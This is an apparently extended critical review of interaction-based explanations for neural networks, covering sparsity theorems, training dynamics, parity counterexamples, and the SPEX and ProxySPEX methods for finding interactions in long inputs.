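Some of the disagreement may come from the extraction method, since even two runs on the same sentence and model can give mostly different lists of interactions. Lou and colleagues follow the method of Chen and colleagues, which has a version that favours interactions shared by several networks. If Lou and colleagues used that version, it produced part of the agreement.

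### Larger groups generalise less well

*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* tests whether a network's interactions generalise to data outside its training set. For each order, the paper compares each group's average effect on training inputs with its average effect on test inputs. When all the effects are positive, the similarity is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones. If two groups average 2 and 1 in training but 1 and 1 in testing, the similarity is 2/3. Similarity was usually higher for low-order interactions than for high-order ones.

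Searching for each interaction across many test inputs takes a lot of computation. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, instead train a second network on the test data. An interaction generalises if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign in each. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to two VGG-16 image classifiers trained on different halves of the same image collection. More than 70% of the first-order effect in one network generalised to the other, compared with 32.75% at the sixth order. Positive effects generalised more than negative ones (42.7% compared with 31.6%).

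The formula for interactions may account for part of this decline, because it magnifies noise more at higher orders. Small independent differences between two networks' outputs would produce errors about 1.4 times their size in a first-order effect and eight times their size in a sixth-order one. High-order effects would therefore disagree more often even if both networks had learned the same thing. Random starting weights also matter, since even networks trained on the same data share only some of their interactions. Training a third network on the first half of the images from a different random start would show how much of the disagreement is unrelated to the data.

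Other evidence links high-order interactions to poor generalisation. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* trained networks with up to 30% wrong labels and found that more wrong labels led to stronger high-order interactions. Adversarial changes to an input were more likely to reverse the sign of a high-order interaction. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, found weaker high-order interactions in networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They argue that random variation in the weights makes such interactions hard to learn.

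Large groups are difficult to learn even without noise. In one experiment, a network with ten inputs of 0 or 1 had to output 1 only when every input in a chosen group was 1. It learned small groups directly. For large groups, it first learned interactions among fewer inputs, then learned interactions among more inputs and gradually dropped the incorrect interactions. Eight chosen inputs are all 1 in only 4 of the 1,024 possible combinations, so few examples distinguish the correct rule from simpler ones.

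### Two phases of training

These findings suggest that a network should learn small groups before large ones. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning Over-Fitted Features* (2024) reports this pattern, and later papers found it in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength is in the middle orders, largely because there are more groups of middle size. Ten inputs, for example, form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one. In the first phase of training, the middle- and high-order effects shrink and the low-order ones grow. In the second, the network gradually gains higher-order interactions. The second phase starts at about the time the gap between test and training error begins to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

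*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* derives the pattern from a simplified model of training. It treats learning as an attempt to fit a fixed set of interactions while noise disturbs each one. The variance of the noise is 2ᵏσ² for an interaction of order k, and σ² falls as training proceeds. If there were only one interaction to learn, with a final effect of w*, the best fit at a given noise level would be

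w = w* / (1 + 4ᵏσ²)

| Order | Share learned at σ² = 0.01 | Share learned at σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 6 | 2% | 71% |

Heavy noise nearly eliminates the sixth-order interaction but hardly affects the first-order one, and the sixth-order interaction grows as the noise fades. The full model matches the measured distributions well, but it takes the finished network's interactions as its targets, and the researchers choose σ² at each stage to give the best match. The match therefore shows that one changing number can describe the shift between orders. It is weaker evidence that noise in the weights causes the shift.

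He and colleagues divide training into three phases instead of two. The first is the same. In the second, the network learns more complex interactions and its error on test data keeps falling, but more and more slowly. In the third, however, the new interactions rarely generalise, and the test error may start to rise. Growth in high-order interactions therefore does not by itself show that training has gone on too long.

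### Deciding when to stop fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model on examples of a particular task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three datasets. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many high-order interactions whose effects largely cancelled. Almost none of the lost interactions appeared in a different language model, but in most cases more than half of the effect of the preserved interactions generalised to another model. After this, the models mainly gained new high-order interactions that cancelled one another, while the gap between test and training error grew.

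The researchers suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The error on held-out data already serves this purpose and takes much less computation. Interactions would justify the extra computation only if they identified a better stopping point, and their correlation with the error gap does not show that they can. They do add some detail about what changes during fine-tuning. Predictions from the preserved interactions alone had a lower test error than predictions from the removed ones or from those that appeared late.

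Zhang, Cheng and colleagues may overcount new interactions, because they count an interaction as preserved only if it stays salient throughout fine-tuning. If an interaction falls just below the threshold and then returns, they count it as new.

### Parts that people chose

People outlined and named the nine parts of each face and motorbike. The transfer tests need such parts because two faces can share an interaction only if their parts correspond. But the parts then have a meaning before anyone runs the network, so an interaction between the eyes and the nose looks like a concept partly because a person outlined the eyes and the nose. The network determines only which parts interact and how strong their effect is.

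A group of meaningful parts is not necessarily meaningful itself. In Li and Zhang's examples, the light, front wheel and mid frame together raised the "motorbike" score, but the handle, front wheel and front frame together usually lowered it. It would be strange to read the second group as evidence against a motorbike. A negative AND effect can also correct for double counting.

Li and Zhang also tried an algorithm that divides photographs of faces into patches of similar pixels without human labels. The interactions were still sparse, and some of the groups resembled two eyes or half a face. This answers part of the objection, but to show that these groups recur on other faces, Li and Zhang give only example pictures, not coverage figures.

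The objection matters less for tables and text, which are already divided into columns and words, but interactions between words can be hard to interpret too. Li and Zhang analysed how the language model OPT-1.3B continues a sentence that describes diabetes as a condition affecting how the body uses and stores "glucoses". "Diabetes" alone had an effect of 3.10 and the pair "body" and "stores" had an effect of 3.08, but all three words together had an effect of −2.01. The last effect makes sense as a correction for overlapping clues, but it does not correspond to any idea a reader would find in the sentence.

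### Whether interactions are concepts

*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* calls interactions "concepts" but cautions that they need not match human thinking. For example, a person finds a small ball and a large ball in a picture equally simple, but the large one covers more pixels and so has a higher order. The paper defends the term by arguing that a short explanation is more likely to reflect what a network has learned than to be a mathematical trick. This argument is weaker when researchers choose the baselines and the split between AND and OR interactions to make the explanation short.

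Although Zhang and colleagues call interactions only a projection of what a network does, they suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons, because interactions transfer between networks and individual neurons do not. The comparison is unequal because two networks have the same input words but no natural pairing between their neurons. Also, any summary calculated from outputs alone, including Shapley values, will transfer between networks with similar outputs.

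One research group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, produced all the studies of interactions in this section. One co-author of Lou and colleagues' study also lists an affiliation with SymtrustAI, which promotes a platform for diagnosing AI models. Independent replications and outside criticism of the four tests seem to be scarce. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* discusses broader doubts about explaining trained networks, including those of Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the research on SEV. It accepts that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same patterns to reach them. The group considers its theorems an answer to such doubts, but the exact match concerns only outputs, so the objection applies to interactions too.

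The group has also changed its wording. The paper that proves sparsity under certain conditions first appeared as *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), and later citations of the published version replace "symbolic concepts" with "interaction primitives". The newer term fits the evidence better, because the tests support the claim that some small groups of input variables have similar joint effects across inputs and networks, but not that these groups are ideas in the ordinary sense.

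## Why interactions are sparse and when they are not

Describing a table of random outputs for ten inputs would take most of the 1,023 possible AND interactions, but trained networks seem to need only a few dozen. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to three conditions on how a network's output changes as more of its input becomes visible. None of the conditions involves weights or activations, so the proof applies to dense networks as well as sparse ones.

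### Three conditions on masked inputs

Let u(S) be the output when only the inputs in S are visible, minus the output when every input is masked. Let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m inputs. For a network with n inputs, the conditions are:

1. No interaction involves more than M inputs, where M is less than n. In symbols, I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.
2. The average output never falls as more inputs become visible: ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
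3. The average output does not drop too steeply under masking: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

The constant p limits how steeply the average can drop. With half of the inputs masked, the average must still be at least half of its full value if p is 1, a quarter if p is 2, and about a thousandth if p is 10.

The second and third conditions concern averages, so an individual input can still lower the output. In the earlier three-input example, input 1 adds 1 by itself and inputs 2 and 3 add 2 together. The average output is 1/3 with one visible input, 4/3 with two and 3 with all three. These averages equal m²/3, so the second condition holds, and the third holds with p = 2. No effect requires all three inputs together, so the first condition holds with M = 2.

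Ren and colleagues defend the first condition by pointing out that an AND interaction among 100 inputs would disappear if any one of them were missing. They consider such an elaborate pattern a sign of overfitting. For smooth functions, they also derive the condition from a stronger one, that all derivatives above order M are zero. Such a function is a polynomial whose terms have at most M factors, so each term can link at most M inputs. Real networks rarely meet this stronger condition, because smooth activation functions usually have non-zero derivatives of every order, but the proof relies only on the first, weaker condition.

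A network can have sparse interactions without meeting the conditions. For example, if the output rises only when inputs 1 and 2 are both visible, the network has a single interaction. But its average output with one visible input is zero, so no value of p satisfies the third condition.

### From average outputs to a number of interactions

The proof starts with A(k), the sum of all effects of order k. An AND interaction among k inputs contributes only when all k are visible. If C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from m, the interaction contributes in a share C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the masked versions with m visible inputs. The average output is therefore

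ū(m) = the sum, over k from 1 to M, of [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] × A(k)

In the three-input example, A(1) is 1 and A(2) is 2. With two visible inputs, the formula gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, as before.

The second and third conditions keep ū(m), a weighted total of the sums A(k), between zero and mᵖ ū(1). From this, Ren and colleagues deduce that each A(k) is at most about n^(p+δ) times ū(1). The δ is needed because sums of different orders can have opposite signs and offset each other in the averages, as a large positive A(4) and a large negative A(5) can. When this happens, the proof's limit on δ becomes loose.

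The last step turns the sums into a number of interactions. Let τ be the threshold for a salient interaction and R(k) the number of salient interactions of order k. Then

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|)

where η(k), the cancellation ratio, is A(k) divided by the total magnitude of the effects of that order.

This kind of bound becomes more useful as the number of inputs grows. With p = 1.2 and δ = 0, nᵖ is about 16 for ten inputs and 251 for a hundred, while the number of possible groups of five grows from 252 to about 75 million. The bound also includes factors for the threshold and the cancellation ratio, but these two would have to be extremely small to close such a gap.

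### Effects that cancel

Suppose an order has three effects, 5, −4 and 1. They sum to 2 and their magnitudes sum to 10, so η is 0.2 and the bound is five times as large as it would be for the same A(k) without cancellation. If the effects sum to zero, η is zero and there is no bound.

The three conditions place no limit on this cancellation. A network could have 22 pairs of inputs with an effect of 1 and another 22 pairs with an effect of −1. The two groups would cancel out in the average output at every level of masking, so these 44 interactions would not affect whether the second and third conditions hold. Using the bound therefore requires measuring η separately. Ren and colleagues treat values well above 1/n as the normal case. They argue that even with smaller values the bound stays far below the number of possible interactions, unless η is exponentially small.

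Lou and colleagues cite this theorem as a guarantee that interactions are few, and say there are usually 50 to 150 per prompt. Their ratio differs from η(k) because they measured cancellation among unshared interactions across all orders together. Still, the cancellation was strong, which suggests that average outputs contain little information about much of a model's list of interactions.

### Checks on three language models

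Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They masked only meaningful words, up to ten per sentence.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Average number of salient interactions | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Average upper bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

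Most values of p were between about 0.9 and 1.5, so average outputs fell roughly in proportion to the number of masked words. A five-layer network trained on television news data averaged 54.4 salient interactions, with a bound of 229.1.

The percentages in the first row apply only to sentences that passed two filters. The researchers discarded a sentence if the model's predicted next word was a common one such as "the", or if the ten words together raised the output by less than a fixed amount. The second filter therefore removed some sentences that were certain to fail the test, namely those whose output was lower with all ten words than with none.

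The evidence for the first condition depends on the noise correction described earlier. To make the interactions sparser, the correction can change each output here by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs. An effect of order six combines 64 outputs, so these changes can alter it by up to 2.56 times that difference. High-order effects are therefore close to zero in the plots partly because the correction shrinks them. The researchers applied the same correction before counting salient interactions.

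Sentences that failed the second condition had more interactions, averaging 42.7, 79.7 and 65.9 for the three models, compared with 29.1, 50.7 and 30.2 for sentences that met it. Even 79.7 is less than a tenth of the possible number. Ren and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete training. The theorem does not cover these sentences, so something else must explain why their interactions are sparse.

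### What the bound adds with ten inputs

The measured bounds exclude roughly 70% to 80% of the possible interactions, but they are not predictions from the three conditions. Because η(k) is A(k) divided by the total magnitude of the effects, A(k)/η(k) equals that total, and the bound is the total divided by the threshold. The same limit holds for any list of numbers. For example, if their magnitudes add up to 100, at most 20 of them can have a magnitude of 5 or more.

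Calculating η also requires knowing every interaction, and anyone who knows them all can count the salient ones directly. For the language models, the threshold was 5% of the largest effect, so bounds of 184 to 293 imply that all the effects together were about 9 to 15 times the largest one. This ratio is a useful measure of how concentrated the effects are, but the direct counts of 29 to 51 are more informative.

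The conditions allow dense interactions when n is small. Ren and colleagues set M to 9 for ten inputs, so the first condition excludes only the interaction among all ten. Suppose a network outputs 1 if any of the first nine inputs is visible and 0 otherwise, and ignores the tenth. The average output is 0.9 with one visible input and 1 with two or more, so it never falls as more inputs become visible, and the third condition holds with p = 0.16. But this network has 511 AND interactions, all salient because each has an effect of 1 or −1.

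All effects of the same order have the same sign in this example, so cancellation within an order does not cause the problem. The sums of successive orders are 9, −36, 84, −126, 126 and so on, which are large but offset one another in the average outputs. In this case δ can be large, and the bound then excludes nothing. A single OR interaction would describe the same network, but the theorem is about AND interactions.

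A better test would increase the number of inputs, since the theorem is about how the number of interactions grows. The second and third conditions take fairly little compute to check on long inputs. Ren and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of masks for each number of visible inputs. With 100 inputs and 50 masks for each number, this takes 5,000 runs of the network instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The cancellation ratio is the obstacle because it depends on the interactions themselves.

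Ren and colleagues also argue that interactions must transfer between inputs, because the total number of patterns would otherwise be enormous. But the three conditions apply to each input separately. If each sentence used 30 of the 1,023 possible interactions, 34 sentences could satisfy them without any two sharing an interaction. Chen and colleagues, from the same research group, cite the theorems but still treat the poor generalisation of interactions as a problem to solve.

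### Monotonicity and smoothness

Zhang and colleagues presented a new version of the argument in August 2026. It includes OR interactions and drops the limit on the order. It keeps the requirement that the average output rises as more inputs become visible, which they call monotonicity, and adds a requirement of smoothness. Let v̄(k) be the average output with k visible inputs, scaled so that the fully masked output is 0 and the full output is below 1. Smoothness means that

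|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. The left side is the change in the gain from one step to the next. If the averages are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the gains are 0.2 and 0.3, so the change is 0.1.

The number of salient interactions is then at most

U = M / (η × ε)

Here M is a total computed from the effects, no longer a limit on the order. One sums the AND effects and the OR effects of each order separately, then adds the magnitudes of these sums. M is the smallest such total for which the sums reproduce all the average outputs to within ε, which is also the threshold for a salient interaction. The cancellation ratio η now covers all orders together.

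In the real models that Zhang and colleagues measured, cancellation was common but rarely extreme. For language models, η averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 in 96.6% of samples. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 in 86.9% of samples.

For each setting of n, C and ε, they estimated M from 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that met both criteria. The 95th percentile of M was at most 7.8 in some settings and at most 108.5 in others. The bound is M divided by both η and ε, but they compare M itself with the number of possible interactions, which makes the bound look tighter than it is. If ε is 0.02, matching the 2% tolerance in their experiments, and η is 0.376, the bound is 133 times M.

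| M | Bound on salient interactions | Share of the effects possible with 10 inputs | Share with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 6% | 0.006% |
| 7.8 | about 1,040 | 51% | 0.05% |
| 108.5 | about 14,400 | More than 100% | 0.7% |

If the average output rises in equal steps from 0 to 1, M is about 1. Even then, the bound exceeds the 10 to 79 salient interactions that Zhang and colleagues counted in real models. As with the first theorem, the bound is not very informative for ten inputs but could be much more useful for twenty.

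Calculating M from each network's own outputs would be more informative, because real networks do not produce random sequences of averages. Zhang and colleagues report that both criteria hold for most inputs, but they did not always use the same masks to test the criteria and count the interactions. For image classifiers, they counted interactions by masking only ten blocks of the five-by-five grid, but tested the criteria by masking any part of the grid, which they had merged into 13 variables.

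### Parity

Parity, the question of whether a number is odd or even, is the clearest case in which interactions are dense. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs is visible and 0 when the number is even. The effect of a set S is a sum of the outputs for all its subsets, with alternating signs. Only the subsets of odd size contribute, and a set of k inputs has 2^(k−1) of them. They all have the same sign, which is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. For every non-empty set, therefore,

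I(S) = (−2)^(|S|−1)

With ten inputs, the effects are:

| Order | Number of groups | Effect of each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | −2 |
| 3 | 120 | 4 |
| 4 | 210 | −8 |
| 5 | 252 | 16 |
| 6 | 210 | −32 |
| 7 | 120 | 64 |
| 8 | 45 | −128 |
| 9 | 10 | 256 |
| 10 | 1 | −512 |

For parity, none of the 1,023 effects is zero, and 386 exceed 5% of the largest. Their magnitudes add up to 29,524, although the output is never more than 1. Parity also breaks all three conditions of the first theorem. It has an interaction among all ten inputs, its average output alternates between 0 and 1 as more inputs become visible, and no value of p allows that average to be 1 with three visible inputs and 0 with two. The effects are dense partly because they are defined as AND interactions, since the same outputs can be written another way with only a constant and one term.

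Ren and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether a list of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It classified all 1,000 training lists correctly. The measured p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with about 1.2 for the language models, which confirms that parity breaks the pattern of gradual decline. The researchers do not report the number of interactions, so the experiment does not directly show that the trained network has dense interactions.

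A small dependence on parity can make exact interactions dense while the averages look normal. Suppose the output is the number of visible inputs, plus 0.1 when that number is odd. With ten inputs, the averages rise at every step (0, 1.1, 2, 3.1 and so on up to 10), and after scaling they meet the smoothness criterion with C = 0.2. But the AND effect of all ten inputs is −51.2, about five times the full output, and 386 effects are larger than 5% of that effect's size. If the description may be off by up to 0.2 (2% of the full output) on each output, ten single-input effects are enough. The number of salient interactions therefore falls from 386 to ten when the method does not have to match such small irregularities.

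### Noise, periodic outputs and large OR relations

Random noise also breaks the first condition, and the interaction formula magnifies it. Ren and colleagues recommend removing the noise before counting interactions. They argue that most effects below the threshold are exactly zero, because otherwise the outputs in the formula would have to cancel almost perfectly by coincidence. But they describe the weak effects they measured as falling off roughly exponentially, which suggests a range of small values rather than a large group of exact zeros.

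Ren and colleagues also list periodic outputs, such as the sine of the sum of the visible inputs, as a dense case, but whether they are dense depends on how much of the cycle the inputs cover. If each visible input adds 90 degrees, the output cycles through 0, 1, 0 and −1. The effect is 1 for a single input, −2 for a pair, 8 for a group of six and −32 for all ten. If each input adds only 6 degrees, all ten cover just 60 degrees, where the sine curve bends gently. Groups of two or more inputs then have effects below 5% of a single input's, so only the ten single-input effects are salient.

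A large OR relation, such as recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches, is also dense when written as AND interactions. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such a relation as one concept and removing it before looking for AND interactions. The average output of an OR relation rises and then levels off, so it easily meets the second and third conditions. The first condition can exclude it only if it covers more than M inputs.

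### Whether the task causes sparsity

Ren and colleagues conclude that interactions are sparse essentially because of the task, not because of the network's architecture or any sparsity in its parameters or internal features. Zhang and colleagues similarly call sparsity a natural consequence of the task's requirements.

Part of this claim is well supported. The proofs use only the network's outputs, so they do not depend on sparse weights or activations. Besides the networks already described, the group found short lists of interactions in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, so sparse interactions evidently do not require a particular architecture.

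But the conditions describe how a trained network behaves on masked inputs, which the task usually does not determine. Two classifiers trained to label complete photographs could agree on every real photograph but give very different answers when a baseline value replaces half the picture. If one of them had a parity term that appeared only on masked inputs, its interactions would be dense but its test accuracy would be unchanged. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by referring to tasks that require "smooth inference on masked/occluded samples", but standard image and language benchmarks rarely require this.

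Interactions can also change while the task stays the same. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* describes how a network first loses and later gains high-order interactions as it trains on one dataset. Adversarial training made interactions sparser in the experiments on tabular data. LLaMA-7B had about 20 more salient interactions per sentence than the other two language models, although all three predicted the next word in text from the same dataset. This comparison is rough because the filters kept somewhat different sentences for each model. These results suggest that the number of interactions depends on the model and its training as well as on the task.

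The claim works best for parity. If masking changes a digit to 0, every masked list is another valid list with its own correct answer. A network that solves the task perfectly must give that answer, so the task alone determines its interactions. Masking a 0 changes nothing, so a list with k ones has 2ᵏ − 1 interactions, which is 3 for two ones and 511 for nine.

A photograph with half its blocks replaced by a baseline usually has no such correct answer, so the network's response depends on how it generalises from complete photographs. Researchers could measure this effect by training networks on the same photographs with and without random masking and comparing the number of interactions at equal accuracy.

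## Finding sparse interactions in long inputs

Computing every interaction among n inputs exactly takes 2ⁿ runs of the network. At a thousand runs a second, 40 inputs would take about 35 years, and a film review can have a thousand words. A second line of research therefore assumes from the start that only a few interactions matter. If so, a well-chosen sample of masks may be enough to find them, even though nobody knows beforehand which they are.

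The idea resembles group testing, which the economist Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 to screen soldiers for syphilis. Testing a mixture of blood from many soldiers would save tests when the disease is rare, because one negative result would clear the whole pool. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) applies group testing to AND interactions. The number of runs needed to find K interactions of at most t inputs each grows in proportion to K × t × log n, where n is the total number of inputs. The paper checks the sparsity assumption on three models with about 20 inputs, few enough to compute every effect. A few thousand of the roughly one million AND effects gave an R² close to 1, though that is still far too many effects for a person to read.

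### Fourier terms and AND terms

The same research group later reported that this algorithm fails in practice, because AND effects magnify noise. It switched to the Boolean Fourier transform, which writes a network's outputs as a sum of parities:

v(x_S) = the sum, over every set T, of (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here S is the set of visible inputs and |S∩T| is the number of visible inputs in T. Each coefficient F(T) counts positively when that number is even and negatively when it is odd. The coefficients come from an average over all 2ⁿ masks:

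F(T) = the average, over every set S, of (−1)^|S∩T| v(x_S)

Suppose the output is 1 when inputs 1 and 2 are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The AND expansion has one term, while the Fourier transform has four, with coefficients of ¼ for the constant, −¼ for each single input and ¼ for the pair. When both inputs are visible, the two negative terms become positive and the sum is 1. When neither is visible, the four terms cancel.

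| Function of k inputs | AND terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all are visible (AND) | 1 | 2ᵏ |
| 1 if an odd number are visible (parity) | 2ᵏ − 1 | 1 and a constant |
| 1 if any is visible (OR) | 2ᵏ − 1 | 2ᵏ |

A function is therefore sparse only relative to a basis, the set of simple functions we add up to build it. The two bases differ less when interactions involve few inputs. A term with at most three inputs becomes at most eight terms in the other basis, so 50 such terms become at most 400.

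The AND effect of a single input is the change it makes to the output when every other input is masked. Its Fourier coefficient, multiplied by −2, is the average change it makes over all possible masks of the other inputs, called the Banzhaf value.

If each output has independent noise with variance σ², this averaging reduces the noise variance of every Fourier coefficient to σ²/2ⁿ, whereas an AND effect of order k has noise variance 2ᵏσ². The Fourier transform therefore stops noise from producing large, meaningless terms, but it does not make a ten-input AND easier to detect, because that AND becomes 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each.

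### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the largest Fourier coefficients without listing all the candidates. It borrows from the theory of error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal.

It first gives each input a random b-digit binary code and uses the codes to build 2ᵇ masks. The Fourier transform of the outputs on these masks gives 2ᵇ numbers, each the sum of a group of the original coefficients. An interaction belongs to the group whose code has a 1 exactly where an odd number of its members' codes have a 1. If "never" has the code 01 and "fails" has 11, the pair belongs to group 10. When few of the original coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.

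SPEX then identifies the interaction by repeating the masks with some chosen inputs switched between visible and masked. The group's sum changes sign if the interaction contains an odd number of the switched inputs. For example, if the only large coefficient in a group is 0.8 for the interaction between "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone changes the sum to −0.8, and switching both words leaves it at 0.8.

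Switching one input at a time would reveal every input in the interaction, but it would take n repetitions. SPEX instead uses a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, to choose which inputs to switch, and needs about t × log₂ n repetitions for interactions of up to t inputs. Decoding is certain to succeed if the number of inputs in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so SPEX can decode a three-word interaction even if noise reverses two signs.

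Two large coefficients sometimes fall into the same group, so SPEX uses three independent sets of codes, at least one of which will probably separate them. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the matching group in every set. This may leave another coefficient alone in its group, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more coefficients.

With b = 8, an input of about a thousand words takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, and an input of 100 words takes 31,488. Inputs of 8 to 11 words take 16,128, which is more than the number of possible masks, so the method doesn't reduce the number of runs for very short texts.

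### Results on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small language model, classifying film reviews, and on a Llama model with three billion parameters answering questions about texts from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and each input is a sentence. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, and each input is a word. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per text.

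| Inputs | Terms found | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average output. SHAP does badly because its values have to add up to the output for the complete text, not predict the outputs for random masks. LIME is a fairer comparison. On the longest reviews, it explains 59% of the variation using only single-word effects, and SPEX explains only 12 percentage points more. Most of what the sparse list predicts for those reviews could therefore come from words acting separately.

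On the shortest reviews, the match is almost perfect, but SPEX used 37% of all possible terms on average, which is hardly sparse. On the longest, it used a share with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Any list that fits on a computer is a negligible share of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so this tiny share is weak evidence of sparsity.

The drop from 370 terms to 82 also does not show that long reviews need fewer interactions, since the fit gets worse too. With 768 groups in total, SPEX could not identify several thousand terms even if the model used them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the outputs have no sparse structure.

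### Boosted trees and hierarchy

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones that matter too.

To test this, they list the input sets with the k largest Fourier coefficients, remove one input at a time from each set, and check whether the smaller set is also on the list. Suppose the list contains the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing input 3 from the pair leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing input 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The pair scores ½ and the other three entries score 1, so the average is 7/8. On 20 examples each of film reviews and image captions, the average stayed above 80%. This score is easy to raise because every single-input term scores 1 if the constant is on the list.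 A stricter score, which requires all the smaller sets to be present, fell somewhat as the list grew but also supported the hierarchy.

A network with a few small AND interactions should produce such a hierarchy, because an AND of three inputs becomes eight equally large coefficients in the Fourier basis, one for each subset of those inputs. The hierarchy is consistent with the earlier findings of sparse AND effects but does not prove them.

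ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the outputs. A tree splits on one input at a time, so it finds the pair {1, 2} most easily if input 1 or input 2 improves the prediction on its own. Fourier coefficients are simple to calculate from a tree. For example, if a tree predicts 3 when a word is visible and 1 when it is masked, the constant is 2 and the word's coefficient is −1. The method keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full list on reviews and captions.

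Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on DistilBERT with reviews of 256 to 512 words, on Llama models with the two question-answering tasks, and on CLIP, which matches images to captions, with 60 to 85 image patches and words. They allowed two to eight times n log₂ n runs, or about 9,000 to 36,000 for a 500-word review. ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO regression on single inputs, and LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs grew. Counting the time to fit the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP.

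A sparse list also makes it easier to find the few inputs whose removal changes the output most, a search closely related to SEV−. The list turns this search into a standard optimisation problem, which takes little time to solve compared with running the model. Butler and colleagues found that removing the chosen inputs from the real texts and images changed the outputs over 20% more than removing the inputs LASSO chose.

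The same method can mask parts of a network instead of its inputs, such as attention heads, which move information between words. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Heads in the first three layers contributed mostly independently, while heads in the last three interacted much more strongly with others in the same layer.

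The trees do poorly when the assumption of hierarchy is false. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten Fourier terms, each involving five inputs, with no terms involving fewer. The function was very sparse, but the trees did not recover it well because no input had an effect on its own that could guide the first split.

### Correcting the surrogate

The trees are a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the surrogate's interactions, which may differ from the network's. Their successor, ProxySHAP, adds a correction:

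interaction in the network = interaction in the surrogate + interaction in the remaining error

The first part is exact, and the method estimates the second from the same masks. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the other leading methods, often by orders of magnitude.

The correction itself is noisy for larger groups of inputs. For interactions of up to k of the n inputs, the upper bound on its variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. With 100 inputs and groups of three, the number of runs should therefore be well above 10,000. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, so it is usually unsuitable for long texts.

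The list of interactions is sparse without the correction, because a tree can assign an interaction to a group of inputs only if they appear together on one path from its root to a leaf. A tree of depth three has at most eight paths with three pairs each, so even a thousand such trees can use at most 24,000 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 inputs. The correction is generally non-zero for every group, so applying it makes the list dense.

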